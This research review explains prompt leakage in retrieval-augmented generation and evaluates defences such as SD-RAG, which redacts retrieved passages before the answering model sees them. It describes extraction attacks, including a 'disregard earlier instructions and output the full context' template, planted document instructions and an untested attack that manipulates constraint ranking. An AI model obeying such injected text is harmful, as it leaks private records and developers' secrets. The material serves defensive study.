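# Evaluating selective-disclosure defences against prompt leakage in retrieval-augmented generation

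## What can leak from a prompt, and who is trying to get it?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages relevant to a user's question from a collection of documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. Organisations use RAG to build chat interfaces to material the model never saw in training, such as case files, contracts and internal manuals. The prompt, which is the text the model receives before it writes its answer, contains these passages alongside the application developer's instructions. Users normally see neither, but with the right wording they can often make the model print them. Researchers call this prompt leakage.

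Developers can instruct the model to keep its prompt confidential, or screen its answers before the user sees them. They can also remove restricted material from the retrieved passages before the answering model receives them. This is a form of selective disclosure, which means releasing the permitted parts of a document while withholding the restricted parts. *SD-RAG* (2026), from the University of Pavia, proposes a framework that does this. How much such a framework protects depends on what else is in the prompt and who is asking.

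### From question to answer

Suppose a hospital runs a RAG application over its ward reports, and a nurse asks which antibiotic the orthopaedic ward now prefers for infected knee replacements. The application first passes the question to an embedding model, which turns a text into an embedding: a list of numbers, often a thousand or so, that represents its meaning. The hospital has already cut its reports into short passages and computed an embedding for each. Software then compares the question's embedding $q$ with every passage's embedding $d$, commonly by cosine similarity:

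$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. The application keeps the few passages with the highest values. Similarity measures topic, not permission, so if the best match is a report that names three patients, those names go into the prompt.

The application then assembles that prompt. Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, built a test system with a typical layout. The prompt starts with the developer instructions, which set the model's task and the style, format and tone of its answers. The retrieved context, in this case the two most relevant documents, comes next, followed by the user's message. The model reads all of it and writes a reply.

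In this literature, "system prompt" always means text that the application places before the user's message. Some papers use the term only for the developer instructions, while Agarwal and colleagues also include the retrieved documents.

### One stream of text

A language model receives its instructions, the retrieved passages and the user's question as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes each new token from everything before it. Chat models use markers to show where one part ends and another begins, and their makers train them to give the developer's part priority. This training makes them more likely to follow the developer's instructions but does not guarantee it. The computation includes no check on whether a sentence comes from someone authorised to give instructions, or whether the user is allowed to read a particular passage. The text an attacker wants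 is already in the sequence, and language models copy earlier text easily.

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, looked inside three open models of seven or eight billion parameters to see why a request for silence so often loses. They combined 10 system prompts, 200 attack messages and 100 defensive instructions (sentences telling the model not to reveal its prompt) into 200,000 test cases per model. For each case they measured attention, the weight a model puts on each earlier token when it computes the next one, and formed the ratio

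$$\text{DAR}=\frac{A_{\text{def}}}{A_{\text{def}}+A_{\text{adv}}}$$

where $A_{\text{def}}$ is the average attention on the defensive instruction and $A_{\text{adv}}$ the average on the attack message. The ratio tended to be lower in successful attacks than in failed ones, and the difference was already there at the first token of the answer.

In their explanation, the model first scores each earlier token by how well it matches what comes next in the answer. Tokens in the user's message score a little higher because the answer responds to the user. On Llama-2-7B, the oldest of the three models, the mean of the non-negative scores was 0.335 for attack tokens and 0.242 for defensive ones. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores, which widens small gaps. Two tokens at those averages would still differ in weight by only about 10% ($e^{0.093}\approx1.10$), so much of the widening presumably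 comes from the few tokens with the highest scores. The evidence is correlational and comes from small models. The explanation is plausible, though, and it is awkward for developers because models use the same matching of answer to user message to respond to ordinary questions.

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker writes instructions into text that the model will read, and the model follows them instead of doing the developer's task. The text may be the attacker's own message or a document that the application fetches later. Agarwal and colleagues define prompt leakage as an injection attack meant to reveal sensitive information from the prompt. By that definition, leakage is one of many uses of injection, which can also make an assistant send an email or give a false answer.

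Yang and colleagues found that DataSentinel, a detector built for prompt injection, caught only 38.3% of the leaking messages in their benchmark of defences. They attribute the misses to the detector looking for signs that someone has hijacked the task, which a request to see earlier text often lacks. A defence that does well against injection in general may therefore do badly against leaking, so tests on general injection are poor evidence about leaking, and vice versa.

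### Instructions and documents

A leak can expose the developer instructions, the retrieved context or both. A competitor can use leaked instructions to copy the application, and an attacker can use them to learn which rules to work around. Leaked context exposes whatever the retrieved documents contain, which in the hospital's case is patient information.

Agarwal and colleagues labelled leaks of documents and instructions separately. They attacked ten models with questions about news, medical, legal and financial documents, adding to each question a request for the contents of the prompt. After that single message, the seven closed models leaked documents in 13.4% of answers and instructions in 10.4%, with answers that leaked both included in each figure. For the three open models, the shares were 15.8% and 5.6%. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates are probably a poor guide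 to current ones. The comparison is still useful because documents leaked more often than instructions in both groups.

Redacting the retrieved passages protects only those passages. A perfect redaction step would leave nothing restricted in them for an attacker to extract, but the developer instructions would be as exposed as before. If the hospital's developer had written a supplier's confidential price into the instructions, the price could still leak. The literature uses "prompt leak" for both problems. *SD-RAG* applies the phrase to sensitive information from retrieved passages, whereas Yang and colleagues mean the hidden system prompt, which in most of the applications they studied was largely the developer's own text. A percentage from either paper is therefore of little use in judging the problem the other one addresses.

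### What the attacker knows and can do

Security researchers set out such differences in a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and of what the defender controls. Attackers can have motives other than curiosity, such as stealing data. Yang and colleagues describe a disclosed flaw in Windsurf, a coding agent, in which attackers could use leaked prompt logic to abuse a poorly protected tool for reading web addresses and steal configuration files. They also cite a 2024 vulnerability report on an email assistant. Crafted messages could expose the assistant's system prompt and bypass its execution controls, and data leaked as a result.

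Threat models differ partly in what the attacker knows. In the black-box setting, which Yang and colleagues assume, the attacker has only the public interface and knows neither the prompt nor the model's internals. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute an effective attack text instead of guessing at one. *SD-RAG* notes that injection defences that rely on further training can still fail against some of the more advanced white-box techniques. With or without the weights, an attacker may also know the defence and design an adaptive attack around it. A black-box attacker can sometimes learn about the defence from a leaked prompt. Of the leaked prompts that Yang and colleagues examined, 0.8% included internal instructions, mainly one platform's own rules for resisting manipulation.

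The number of messages also matters. One attempt might be a single message, many messages in separate conversations, or several in one conversation, each building on the last reply. Yang and colleagues allow unlimited queries, while Agarwal and colleagues allow two messages in the same conversation. In a RAG application, each new question also fetches new passages, so an attacker who keeps asking sees more of the collection than any one prompt contains.

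An attacker may also be able to write to the document store. If only hospital staff can add documents, the attacker can only submit questions. But many stores also take in emails, uploaded forms or web pages, and anyone who can add a document can plant instructions in it. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary, notes that an injection in a RAG collection outlasts the session and affects every later interaction that reads from the store. An untrusted store is a particular problem for pre-redaction, which removes restricted content before the answering model receives it, because if a language model does the redacting, it has to read the planted text too.

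### How often real applications leak

Yang and colleagues also ran the largest field measurement so far. They selected 1,200 applications, balanced across popularity, function and category, with 200 from each of six commercial platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi Agent Platform, Baidu AgentBuilder and Tencent Yuanqi. They tested each application with a set of attack messages from open-source security communities, sending every message ten times because a model can answer the same message differently each time.

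The developers of these applications do not publish their prompts, so the team needed a way to tell real leaks from invented ones. Where they could reach the developer, they asked for confirmation. Otherwise, they required output with consistent content in at least seven of the ten repeats, and two researchers who reviewed the logs independently had to agree. Consistency is weaker evidence than a developer's confirmation, because an application's name and public description may suggest its likely instructions, and a model could invent much the same text in all ten repeats. Some of the confirmed leaks may therefore be partly invented, though this seems unlikely to be true of most of them.

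Across the six platforms, 1,064 of 1,200 applications (89%) leaked, with rates ranging from 81.0% to 93.5% by platform. An application counts as leaking if at least one message in the set worked, so these figures are not comparable with those of Agarwal and colleagues, who report the share of single attempts that succeed. The per-application share is larger, and it is the one that matters to an attacker with unlimited tries. The messages were public, and the attacker needed no special skill.

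About 52% of the leaking applications, or roughly 553, carried a defensive instruction. The prompts of the 136 applications that did not leak stayed hidden, and some of those may also have carried one. The failure rate for defensive instructions was therefore between about 80%, if all 136 had one (553 of 689), and 100%, if none did.

The leaked prompts held the following, with approximate counts worked out from the percentages:

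| Content of the leaked prompt | Share of leaking applications | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Task logic and operating rules | 100% | 1,064 |
| Workflow details, such as tool names and parameters | 5.1% | 54 |
| Knowledge-base content, including private documents | 4.7% | 50 |
| Developer's personal details | 2.9% | 31 |
| Access secrets, such as API keys | 1.6% | 17 |
| Sensitive internal instructions | 0.8% | 8 or 9 |

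The 4.7% is the most relevant figure for a defence that redacts documents, but its small size is probably not reassuring. It is a share of all leaking applications, including those with no document collection to leak, and two of the six platforms mainly host applications built around a system prompt alone. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, where every prompt contained documents and the attack asked for them, documents leaked more often than instructions did. The field study shows that deployed products do leak private documents, but the 4.7% does not measure how often RAG applications in particular leak them.

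All six vendors acknowledged the reports. Alibaba and Baidu classed the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities, and the other four assigned no formal severity level. OpenAI says in its public policy that model-safety problems fit poorly in a bug-bounty programme because they are not separate bugs that can be fixed directly.

### The OWASP entry

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten most critical risks for applications built on language models. Papers on prompt leakage often cite the 2025 edition. In its entry *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, OWASP plays down the risk of the leak itself. It advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. The danger lies in putting sensitive information such as passwords in the prompt, and in leaving the model to decide who may do what. An attacker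 who never sees the exact wording can still work out most of the rules by using the application and watching its answers.

OWASP (2026) issued a new edition in August, in which, according to Invicti, that entry became LLM08:2026 Hidden Context Exposure. The new entry is broader, covering anything in the model's input that the end user does not see, including tool descriptions and policy text that a RAG pipeline retrieves. Severity ranges from informational to critical, depending on what the context contains. A leaked patient record would presumably also fall under sensitive information disclosure, which ranks second on the list, behind prompt injection.

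A vote among practitioners accounts for three-quarters of the ranking, and 7,714 recorded incidents account for the rest. Invicti reports that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on the incidents alone, which OWASP attributes to teams' efforts to defend against it. Underreporting may be another reason, at least for leaks, because most vendors in the field measurement gave the problem no severity rating, and a leak that nobody files as a vulnerability is unlikely to reach a public database.

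OWASP now advises developers to assume that attackers can discover hidden context. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with the project, adds that developers should keep credentials and other secrets out of that context and never rely on it as the only control on authorisation. This advice is easy to follow for passwords but harder for documents, because a RAG application works by putting them in the prompt. Its developer therefore has to decide which text may enter the prompt for each user and each question. Access rights on whole files are enough in simple cases, but not when a ward report contains both the antibiotic a nurse asked about and the names of three patients.

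## How does selective disclosure keep restricted text away from the answering model?

When a ward report contains both the answer to a nurse's question and the names of three patients, the names have to be removed before the answering model receives the report. *SD-RAG* uses a second language model, the redacting model, whose prompt does not include the user's question. The Pavia team base this design on what they call the prompt sanitization principle, under which a prompt must not contain both unfiltered database data and unfiltered user input if its output goes directly to an untrusted person.

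An ordinary RAG application breaks this rule with every question, because one prompt holds both the passages and the user's message. SD-RAG uses two prompts. The first contains the retrieved passages and the constraints, which are short natural-language rules such as "hide the names of patients". In the paper's notation, the redacting model $LM_r$ turns the retrieved context $C$ and the constraints $X$ into a redacted context:

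$$C_r = LM_r(C, X)$$

The user's message $p$ enters only at the next step, when the answering model computes $LM(C_r, p)$. An attacker who makes the answering model print all its retrieved context gets $C_r$, not $C$.

SD-RAG keeps the question and the raw passages in separate prompts, although its rule, read literally, would let them share one as long as the output went to another model first. If they shared a prompt, an attacker could ask the redacting model to leave the names in. The rule also sets no standard for the filtering. If the redacting model misses a name, the answering model receives it with the rest of the text, and an attacker can try to extract it as they would from an ordinary RAG application.

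### Attaching constraints to passages

A hospital may have hundreds of constraints, most of them irrelevant to any one question. SD-RAG therefore retrieves constraints much as it retrieves documents, an approach its developers describe as a RAG within the RAG.

At indexing time, the software embeds both the document passages, or chunks, and the constraints. It then attaches each constraint to the $N$ chunks with the highest cosine similarity to it, where the operator chooses $N$. Each chunk stores its list of constraints along with the similarity scores.

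When a question arrives, the process runs as follows:

1. The software retrieves the chunks most similar to the question, up to a token budget.
2. It pools the constraints attached to those chunks.
3. It ranks the pooled constraints and keeps the top $K$.
4. It joins the chunks into one text, and the redacting model applies the $K$ constraints to it.
5. The answering model receives the redacted text and the question.

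The constraints apply to the whole joined text. If only one of three retrieved chunks carries the patient-name rule, the redacting model should still remove names from the other two.

The hospital could avoid the delay at step 4 by redacting every chunk in advance. *SD-RAG* gives two reasons for waiting. Redaction takes a lot of work, which would be wasted if the hospital later dropped a constraint. Some constraints also matter only when several chunks are combined. For example, one chunk might list patients by bed number and another might give the diagnosis for bed 12.

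*Not All Entities are Created Equal* (2026), which proposes a way of anonymising RAG collections, argues instead for protecting text before indexing, because many organisations send raw documents to outside embedding services and store them in databases they do not fully control. Sensitive text may therefore be exposed before any model writes an answer. SD-RAG assumes a trusted database, so it does not address this risk. Late redaction seems reasonable for a hospital that runs the embedding model, the database and the redacting model on its own machines. If an outside company runs any of them, that company receives the unredacted text.

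SD-RAG also has an optional module that groups related chunks, has a language model summarise each group, and repeats the process on the summaries. The team expected this to help privacy because a summary drops specific details and may bring together chunks that trigger a constraint only in combination. They tested it with the rephrasing form of redaction on their full set of synthetic articles. Replacing the original chunks with summaries raised the privacy score (the share of relevant constraints that an answer does not break) from 0.739 to 0.813, but lowered the completeness score (how much of the permitted reference answer survives) from 0.637 to 0.535. Indexing both gave scores of 0.749 and 0.623, so adding summaries made little difference when the original chunks were kept.

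### Finding the right constraints

The redacting model can enforce only the constraints it receives. If the software fails to retrieve the patient-name rule, the model receives no instruction to remove names, even if it would have removed them well.

Embedding similarity is an imperfect way to find the right constraints because it measures topic. "Anna Rossi went home on Friday" contains a patient's name but has little in common with the constraint "hide the names of patients". A passage about the hospital's policy on patient names would probably score higher, though it may contain no names. The team suggest a cross-encoder as a possible improvement. It processes a constraint and a chunk together to produce a single score, whereas the present method compares embeddings computed separately.

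*SD-RAG* tests constraint retrieval on a collection of 20 short synthetic articles, about 13,600 tokens in all. The team split them into 639 chunks, so the average chunk was only about 21 tokens long, roughly a sentence. They had 120 constraints and attached each to its 50 most similar chunks. Their main measure was recall at $K$:

$$R@K=\frac{\text{relevant constraints among the top } K}{\text{all relevant constraints}}$$

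If a text needs four constraints and the top $K$ includes three, recall is 75% and one constraint goes unenforced. The team also measured average precision, which is higher when relevant constraints rank near the top. They prioritized recall because a missing constraint can expose private text, while an unnecessary one at worst removes something harmless.

$N=50$ was generous for a collection of this size. An average article had 32 chunks, so a constraint could attach to every chunk of its own article and still have 18 attachments to spare. A hospital might have 100,000 chunks, with patients' names in many thousands of them. At $N=50$, the patient-name rule would attach to 0.05% of the collection, and a question that retrieved none of those 50 chunks would not bring the rule into the pool. The operator can raise $N$, but the test doesn't show how far. It would probably be safer to apply a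 rule this broad to every question than to rely on retrieval to select it.

The team compared five ways of ranking the pooled constraints. In the formulas below, $x$ is a constraint, $q$ the user's question, and $D$ the set of retrieved chunks $d$.

| Basis of the ranking | Score | Question enters the formula? |
|---|---|---|
| All retrieved chunks joined together | $\text{sim}(x,\text{concat}(D))$ | No |
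| The question | $\text{sim}(x,q)$ | Yes |
| The most similar chunk | $\max_{d\in D}\text{sim}(x,d)$ | No |
| The average over chunks | $\frac{1}{\lvert D\rvert}\sum_{d\in D}\text{sim}(x,d)$ | No |
| The average, weighted by each chunk's relevance | $\frac{1}{\lvert D\rvert}\sum_{d\in D}\text{sim}(d,q)\,\text{sim}(x,d)$ | Yes |

Suppose the nurse's question about antibiotics retrieves two chunks. The first comes from a patient's record and has a similarity of 0.8 to the question. The second, from a staff rota, has a similarity of 0.3. The patient-name rule has similarities of 0.5 to the record and 0.3 to the rota, and a rule about staff phone numbers has 0.2 and 0.7. (All these values are invented.) Ranking by the most similar chunk puts the phone rule first, at 0.7 against 0.5, because of a chunk that hardly matters to the question. The plain average also puts it first, though only by 0.45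 to 0.40. The weighted average reverses the order:

$$\text{names: }\frac{0.8\times0.5+0.3\times0.3}{2}=0.245\qquad \text{phones: }\frac{0.8\times0.2+0.3\times0.7}{2}=0.185$$

With room for just one constraint, only the last method would protect the patient's name.

The results in *SD-RAG* fit this pattern. Ranking constraints by their most similar chunk did worse than ranking them by the joined chunks or by the question, which *SD-RAG* attributes to constraints that closely match one irrelevant chunk. Averaging similarity across chunks reduced the problem, and weighting the average helped slightly more. The paper names the weighted version as best when discussing individual methods but credits "average similarity" in its closing comparison, so the difference between the two was probably too small to matter much. Raising $K$ is the simplest remedy and improved recall for all five methods,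 but each extra constraint gives the redacting model more to do and another chance to remove something useful.

### The influence of the user's question

SD-RAG keeps the user's question out of the redaction prompt, but the question still influences earlier steps. It determines which chunks the software retrieves, and those chunks determine which constraints enter the pool. In two of the five ranking methods, including the one that performed best, the question also affects which constraints the software keeps.

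The design suggests a possible attack, which the Pavia team did not test. In the example above, suppose the attacker rewords the question so that its similarity to the patient's record falls to 0.4 and its similarity to the rota rises to 0.8. The retriever still returns both chunks. The weighted score is now 0.22 for the patient-name rule and 0.32 for the phone rule, so with $K=1$ the software drops the patient-name rule and the redacting model leaves the name in place. A question that mixes two topics might be enough, without any injected instruction, and an ordinary user could ask one by accident.

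A real system would use a larger $K$, which makes this attack harder. Keeping every pooled constraint would remove the ranking stage as a target. The attacker could still look for chunks that contain restricted text but carry no suitable constraint, and a small $N$ leaves more of those. How often such questions would succeed is unknown. A test would need an attacker who tries to influence retrieval as well as the answering model.

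### Masking and rephrasing

Once the software has chosen the constraints, the redacting model can apply them in two ways. In extractive redaction, the model identifies the restricted words and the software replaces them with placeholders. In rephrasing, which *SD-RAG* calls periphrastic redaction, the model rewrites the text to satisfy the constraints while keeping its general meaning. Both methods use few-shot prompts, which include a few worked examples, and handle the constraints in batches.

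Take the sentence "After her knee replacement became infected, Anna Rossi received 2 g of flucloxacillin every six hours." One batch contains the constraint to hide patients' names, and another contains the constraint to hide specific doses of medicine.

For extraction, the redacting model first lists "Anna Rossi" as a patient's name. It then goes back to the original sentence and lists "2 g" as a dose. Only after the last batch does the software make all the replacements:

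> After her knee replacement became infected, HIDDEN received HIDDEN of flucloxacillin every six hours.

For rephrasing, the model rewrites the sentence after each batch and uses the new version for the next one. The first pass might produce "After her knee replacement became infected, a patient received 2 g of flucloxacillin every six hours." The second pass starts from that sentence and might produce:

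> After her knee replacement became infected, a patient received regular doses of flucloxacillin.

Both versions still give the nurse the name of the antibiotic, but they can fail in different ways. Extraction leaves everything outside the listed spans unchanged, so the redacting model cannot introduce errors there. But the model must list every form of a restricted item. If it lists only "Anna Rossi", a later "Ms Rossi" will stay in the text. It must also decide where each span ends. The extraction above left in "every six hours", which is arguably part of the dose. Rephrasing deals more naturally with information spread over a sentence, but a mistake in one pass carries over to the next, and the model may drop or change facts that no constraint covers.

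The Pavia team delay the replacements in extraction because they found it less error-prone. Otherwise, the model would have to search text that already contained placeholders from earlier batches. Their redactor outputs only a list of spans, and a formal grammar forces the model to keep to that format. *RedacBench* (2026), a benchmark for redaction by language models, includes a masking prompt that asks for more. It gives the model a list of security policies and a text, and the model writes out its reasoning and then reproduces the whole text with the violations masked, all in a single response. The benchmark also includes a method that starts by listing each violation with a reason, which is closer to SD-RAG's extraction step.

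Redacting separately requires at least two model calls per question instead of the one a single prompt needs, and more if the constraints fill several batches. Rephrasing was faster on average than extraction, which surprised the team because a list of a few spans is much shorter than a rewritten text. They attribute part of the difference to the grammar, which the software has to check at every token. They do not consider the added delay dramatic, even on a T4, a relatively modest graphics processor.

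### Assumptions

*SD-RAG* assumes that nobody has planted instructions in the document store. It acknowledges that a malicious chunk could disable the constraints, but considers the assumption realistic for a small organisation where only trusted members can add documents.

They also treat the constraints as independent. Suppose one constraint requires the model to hide everything that could identify a patient, and another requires it to hide bed numbers. The first arguably implies the second, but if the software retrieves only the first, it does not look for the second. The redacting model may or may not work out that a bed number can identify someone. An administrator therefore relies on the model's judgment when writing a few broad constraints, and more on retrieval when writing many narrow ones.

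The paper also assumes that the redacting model has not been fine-tuned on the sensitive data. It expresses this as $I(C;\theta_{LM_r})=0$, meaning that the mutual information between the retrieved context and the model's weights is zero, so knowing the weights would tell an attacker nothing about the context. The answering model needs the same property. If a hospital had fine-tuned the answering model on patient records, it might reproduce a name that the redacting model had correctly removed.

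The attacker has no background knowledge of the collection, which excludes attempts to identify a masked person by combining an answer with outside facts. The later version of *SD-RAG* also limits its claims to an external attacker who asks a single question.

### Other designs that separate the question from the data

Limiting what the answering model receives is an older idea than SD-RAG. Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, applied it to personal assistants that deal with outside parties for a user. An assistant booking a restaurant table may need to give the user's phone number but not the user's medical history. They studied an attack called context hijacking, in which an attacker invents circumstances, such as an emergency, that would seem to justify sharing more.

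Their defence also uses two models. The first, called the minimizer, receives the user's data $U$ and the task $t_p$ that the user set, and selects the data the task requires:

$$U_{min}=M_d(t_p,U)$$

Here $d$ is a general privacy directive from the user. The second model talks to the outside party and has access only to $U_{min}$. The user sets the task before the conversation begins, so nothing the outside party writes can affect the selection. If the outside party legitimately needs something else, the request goes to the user for approval.

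The isolation is stronger than in SD-RAG because a trusted person defines the assistant's task. In a RAG application, the person asking the question may be the attacker, and the software selects what to retrieve based on little more than that question.

Bagdasarian and colleagues tested the design with 20 synthetic user profiles of 26 fields each, across eight tasks. On an easier subset, an assistant built on Gemini Ultra with access to all the data withheld 94.4% of the private items when the outside party asked plainly and 45.2% under context hijacking. With the minimizer, the figures were 97.2% and 96.7%. However, the share of appropriate items that the assistant provided under plain questioning fell from 98.9% to 88.7%. Under attack, GPT-4 withheld 86.8% of the private items with the minimizer and 31.4% without it. These models are now old, and Gemini Ultra had an advantage because it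 also produced the labels for what was private. Still, the improvement was large for all four models tested, because the second model cannot reveal a record it does not have, though it may still guess some details.

The minimizer's mistakes limit this protection. On the full set of fields and tasks, the Gemini Ultra version withheld 96.8% of private items under plain questioning when the task description named both the general domain and the specific scenario. This fell to 68.6% when the description gave only the domain, such as scheduling or recommendations. SD-RAG similarly depends on constraints specific enough for the redacting model to apply. Its editing is also harder, because it must redact running text, whereas the profiles in this test were lists of labelled fields.

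*SecureRAG*, a paper from a NeurIPS workshop on generative AI for health, relies on encryption, whereas SD-RAG relies on a model's judgment. It separates searching from fetching documents. The search uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. The documents are protected with attribute-based encryption, so a key opens a document only if its holder has the right attributes, such as a role or a department. This is a firmer barrier than a redacting model because a persuasive message does not change what a key can open.

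*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) places SecureRAG among access controls and protected architectures, which it finds commonly reduce usefulness, speed or retrieval quality. SecureRAG's reported overhead is only 0.05 seconds, which is surprisingly low for encrypted search. However, it doesn't solve the hospital's problem with the mixed ward report, because a key normally opens the whole document unless someone has first split or redacted it.

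A third approach drops the list of restricted items altogether. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *KFS-RAG*, replace the retrieved passages with a few short facts relevant to the question. A small model, GPT-2, first drafts an answer from the passages and the question. The software uses the model's attention weights to pick three phrases in the passages that had the most influence on the draft. It then removes each phrase in turn and measures the effect:

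$$K_w=\left|\mathcal{L}(c\oplus q,y)-\mathcal{L}(c'_w\oplus q,y)\right|$$

In this formula, $c$ is the retrieved text, $c'_w$ is the same text without the phrase $w$, $q$ is the question, $y$ is the draft answer, and $\oplus$ joins two texts. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is higher when the model gives the draft a lower probability. The phrase with the largest effect becomes the keyword. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, receives the passages and the keyword and writes a short set of facts. The answering model gets only these facts from the collection.

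This limits how much text can leak without controlling which text leaks. If someone asks which patient had an infected knee replacement, the patient's name is the most relevant fact, and the method would presumably pass it on. The question also has more influence than in SD-RAG, because the drafting step processes it together with the unredacted passages. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the software chose the manufacturer's name as the keyword for a question about who made a telescope component. When they added a request to print the retrieved text, the keyword changed to "space telescope", and the resulting fact no longer mentioned the manufacturer. The attack obtained very little, but it changed what the second model wrote about.

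On a collection of doctor–patient conversations, untargeted attacks recovered 43.5% of chunks from an ordinary RAG system and 16.4% from the version with substituted facts. With keywords chosen at random, they recovered 17.5%, and the results were just as close on the other two datasets. Nearly all the protection therefore seems to come from giving the answering model less text. The choice of keyword does affect answer quality. On questions that require linking several facts, overlap with the reference answer (ROUGE-L) was 0.593 for ordinary RAG, 0.474 with the chosen keyword and 0.070 with random ones.

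Zhang and colleagues also planted adversarial instructions in the documents themselves, a case that SD-RAG's clean-store assumption excludes. On open-domain questions, the share of chunks recovered under SD-RAG rose only from 21.0% to 24.0%, compared with 72.4% for ordinary RAG. On questions that link several facts, however, a model simply instructed to refuse such requests leaked less than SD-RAG by every measure reported and gave answers of almost the same quality, with an overlap of 0.465.

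## What did the single-turn test find, and how hard was the attack?

The Pavia team tested SD-RAG against a user who sends one message telling the model to print its context. Answers from SD-RAG's extractive form broke about 22% of the relevant constraints. Answers from the single-prompt baseline, which puts the unredacted documents, the constraints and the user's question in one prompt, broke 80%. The attack used a single handwritten template, and both models were small.

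### The test collection

No existing dataset suited the task, so *SD-RAG* built one with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. Gemini first proposed article topics and the kinds of sensitive information each article might contain, such as patients' names and specific doses in a medical record. It then wrote a short article on each topic and listed the words that gave away each kind of information.

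Next, Gemini wrote questions and answers based on the article. The team matched constraints to questions by keyword. For example, if a question or its answer contained a patient's name, the constraint about patients' names counted as relevant. Gemini then removed the sensitive details from each question and answer, and the edited answer became the reference answer. The team checked the results by hand.

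As a result, the questions tend to touch on restricted information. For example, one question in the paper asks which cardiologist a patient consulted, while one of the constraints is to hide doctors' names. Most questions in a real hospital would conflict less with the constraints, so the leak rates for plain questions are probably higher than in everyday use.

The 20 articles averaged about 680 tokens and six constraints each. For the attack test, the team indexed each article as a separate collection, so the software presumably had only a few constraints to choose from and was unlikely to miss the right one. The experiment therefore mainly tests redaction, and is weak evidence about whether SD-RAG would find the right constraint in a large collection.

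### The attack and the scores

The attack template contained an instruction to disregard earlier ones and output the full context. The team ran the questions with and without the template on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3 8B, two open models from 2024. Both were quantised to about four bits per parameter to save memory. The scores are averages over the two models.

| Defence | Attack | Privacy score | Completeness score |
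|---|---|---|---|
| Single-prompt baseline | No | 0.502 | 0.689 |
| Single-prompt baseline | Yes | 0.199 | 0.583 |
| SD-RAG, rephrasing | No | 0.729 | 0.622 |
| SD-RAG, rephrasing | Yes | 0.585 | 0.584 |
| SD-RAG, extraction | No | 0.827 | 0.598 |
| SD-RAG, extraction | Yes | 0.779 | 0.582 |

The attack lowered the privacy score by 30 percentage points for the baseline, 14 for rephrasing and 5 for extraction.

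The paper's abstract claims an improvement of up to 58%, which is the difference in percentage points between the scores for extraction and the baseline under attack ($0.779-0.199=0.580$). The relative increase in the score is about 290%. The share of broken constraints fell from 80% to 22%, a relative reduction of 72%.

Extraction already led the baseline by 32 points on plain questions, before any attack, and the attack added another 26. Much of the gap therefore reflects how badly two small models follow privacy rules when answering a question would break one.

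On plain questions, extraction scores nine points below the baseline for completeness. Under attack, all three methods score about 0.58. The team attributes this to the model ignoring the question in every case and reproducing its context, which matches the reference answer less closely than a proper answer would. The completeness scores under attack therefore don't measure how useful each method is.

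### What the redacting model missed

Even under attack, SD-RAG can print only its redacted context, so any patient's name in the output is one that the redacting model missed. The attack on the answering model therefore in effect tests the redacting model. On that reading, extraction left telltale words in the text for at least 22% of the relevant constraints.

Plain questions don't reveal all of these misses, because a normal answer repeats only part of the context. With rephrasing, answers broke 27% of the constraints on plain questions and 41% under attack. The rephrased text apparently still contained a lot of restricted material that ordinary answers happened to leave out.

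Once an attacker has the whole redacted context, they cannot extract anything more from the answering model with a cleverer message. This is a strength of pre-redaction, and it makes the choice of template less important than it would be for a defence that relies on the model following instructions. But the template probably did not always produce the whole context. The baseline privacy score was 0.199, even though nothing had been redacted and a full printout should have broken nearly every relevant constraint, bringing the score close to zero.

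For about a fifth of the constraints, the attack did not reveal the restricted words, either because the model failed to print them or because the software had not retrieved the passage that contained them. If the model failed to print them, and the template missed the same share of what extraction had left in the text, the redacting model's true miss rate was about 28% ($0.221/0.801$). The same calculation gives 52% for rephrasing. If the passages were not retrieved, the original figures of 22% and 41% are correct. A simple check would be to search the redacted context for restricted words, without running an attack.

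### Summaries, delay and statistical uncertainty

In the team's separate test of summaries, privacy improved somewhat but completeness fell. They take the modest privacy gain as a sign that their method is robust even when the original passages stay in the index. They report no attack condition for this test, so it is unclear how much summaries would help against an attacker. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) did run attacks in *LeakDojo*, a framework for testing leakage from RAG systems, and found a similar trade-off. Adding a summariser between retrieval and answering cut leakage substantially but made the answers less faithful to the documents.

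The summary test also allows a rough estimate of how much the two models differed. It used only Llama-3 8B with rephrasing, which scored 0.739 for privacy on the original passages. The two-model average for rephrasing on plain questions was 0.729, so if the set-ups otherwise matched, Qwen2.5 7B scored about 0.719, nearly the same as Llama. No similar comparison is available for the attacked scores, where one model may have resisted the template much better than the other.

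Extraction gave the most privacy but was slower than rephrasing. Rephrasing would probably lose its speed advantage with longer texts, because it rewrites everything for every batch of constraints.

*SD-RAG* reports neither the number of questions nor confidence intervals. Questions about the same article share their constraints and much of their text, so the number of articles limits the precision even with hundreds of questions. Suppose the average privacy score varied between articles with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error over 20 articles would be $0.2/\sqrt{20}\approx0.045$, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.09, or 9 points. The 58-point gap is much larger than that. Extraction's 5-point drop under attack is smaller and so less certain, although comparing the same articles with and without the attack would remove some of the noise.

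### A narrower claim in the published version

The January 2026 preprint called SD-RAG "prompt-injection-resilient" in its title, and its abstract claimed strong resilience to injection attacks on the answering model. The published version of *SD-RAG* limits the claim in its title to secure selective disclosure "against single-turn prompt-leaking attacks". Its abstract repeats that limit, calls the improvement over the baseline "promising" and specifies that the 58% refers to a "keyword-based" privacy score that the team introduced.

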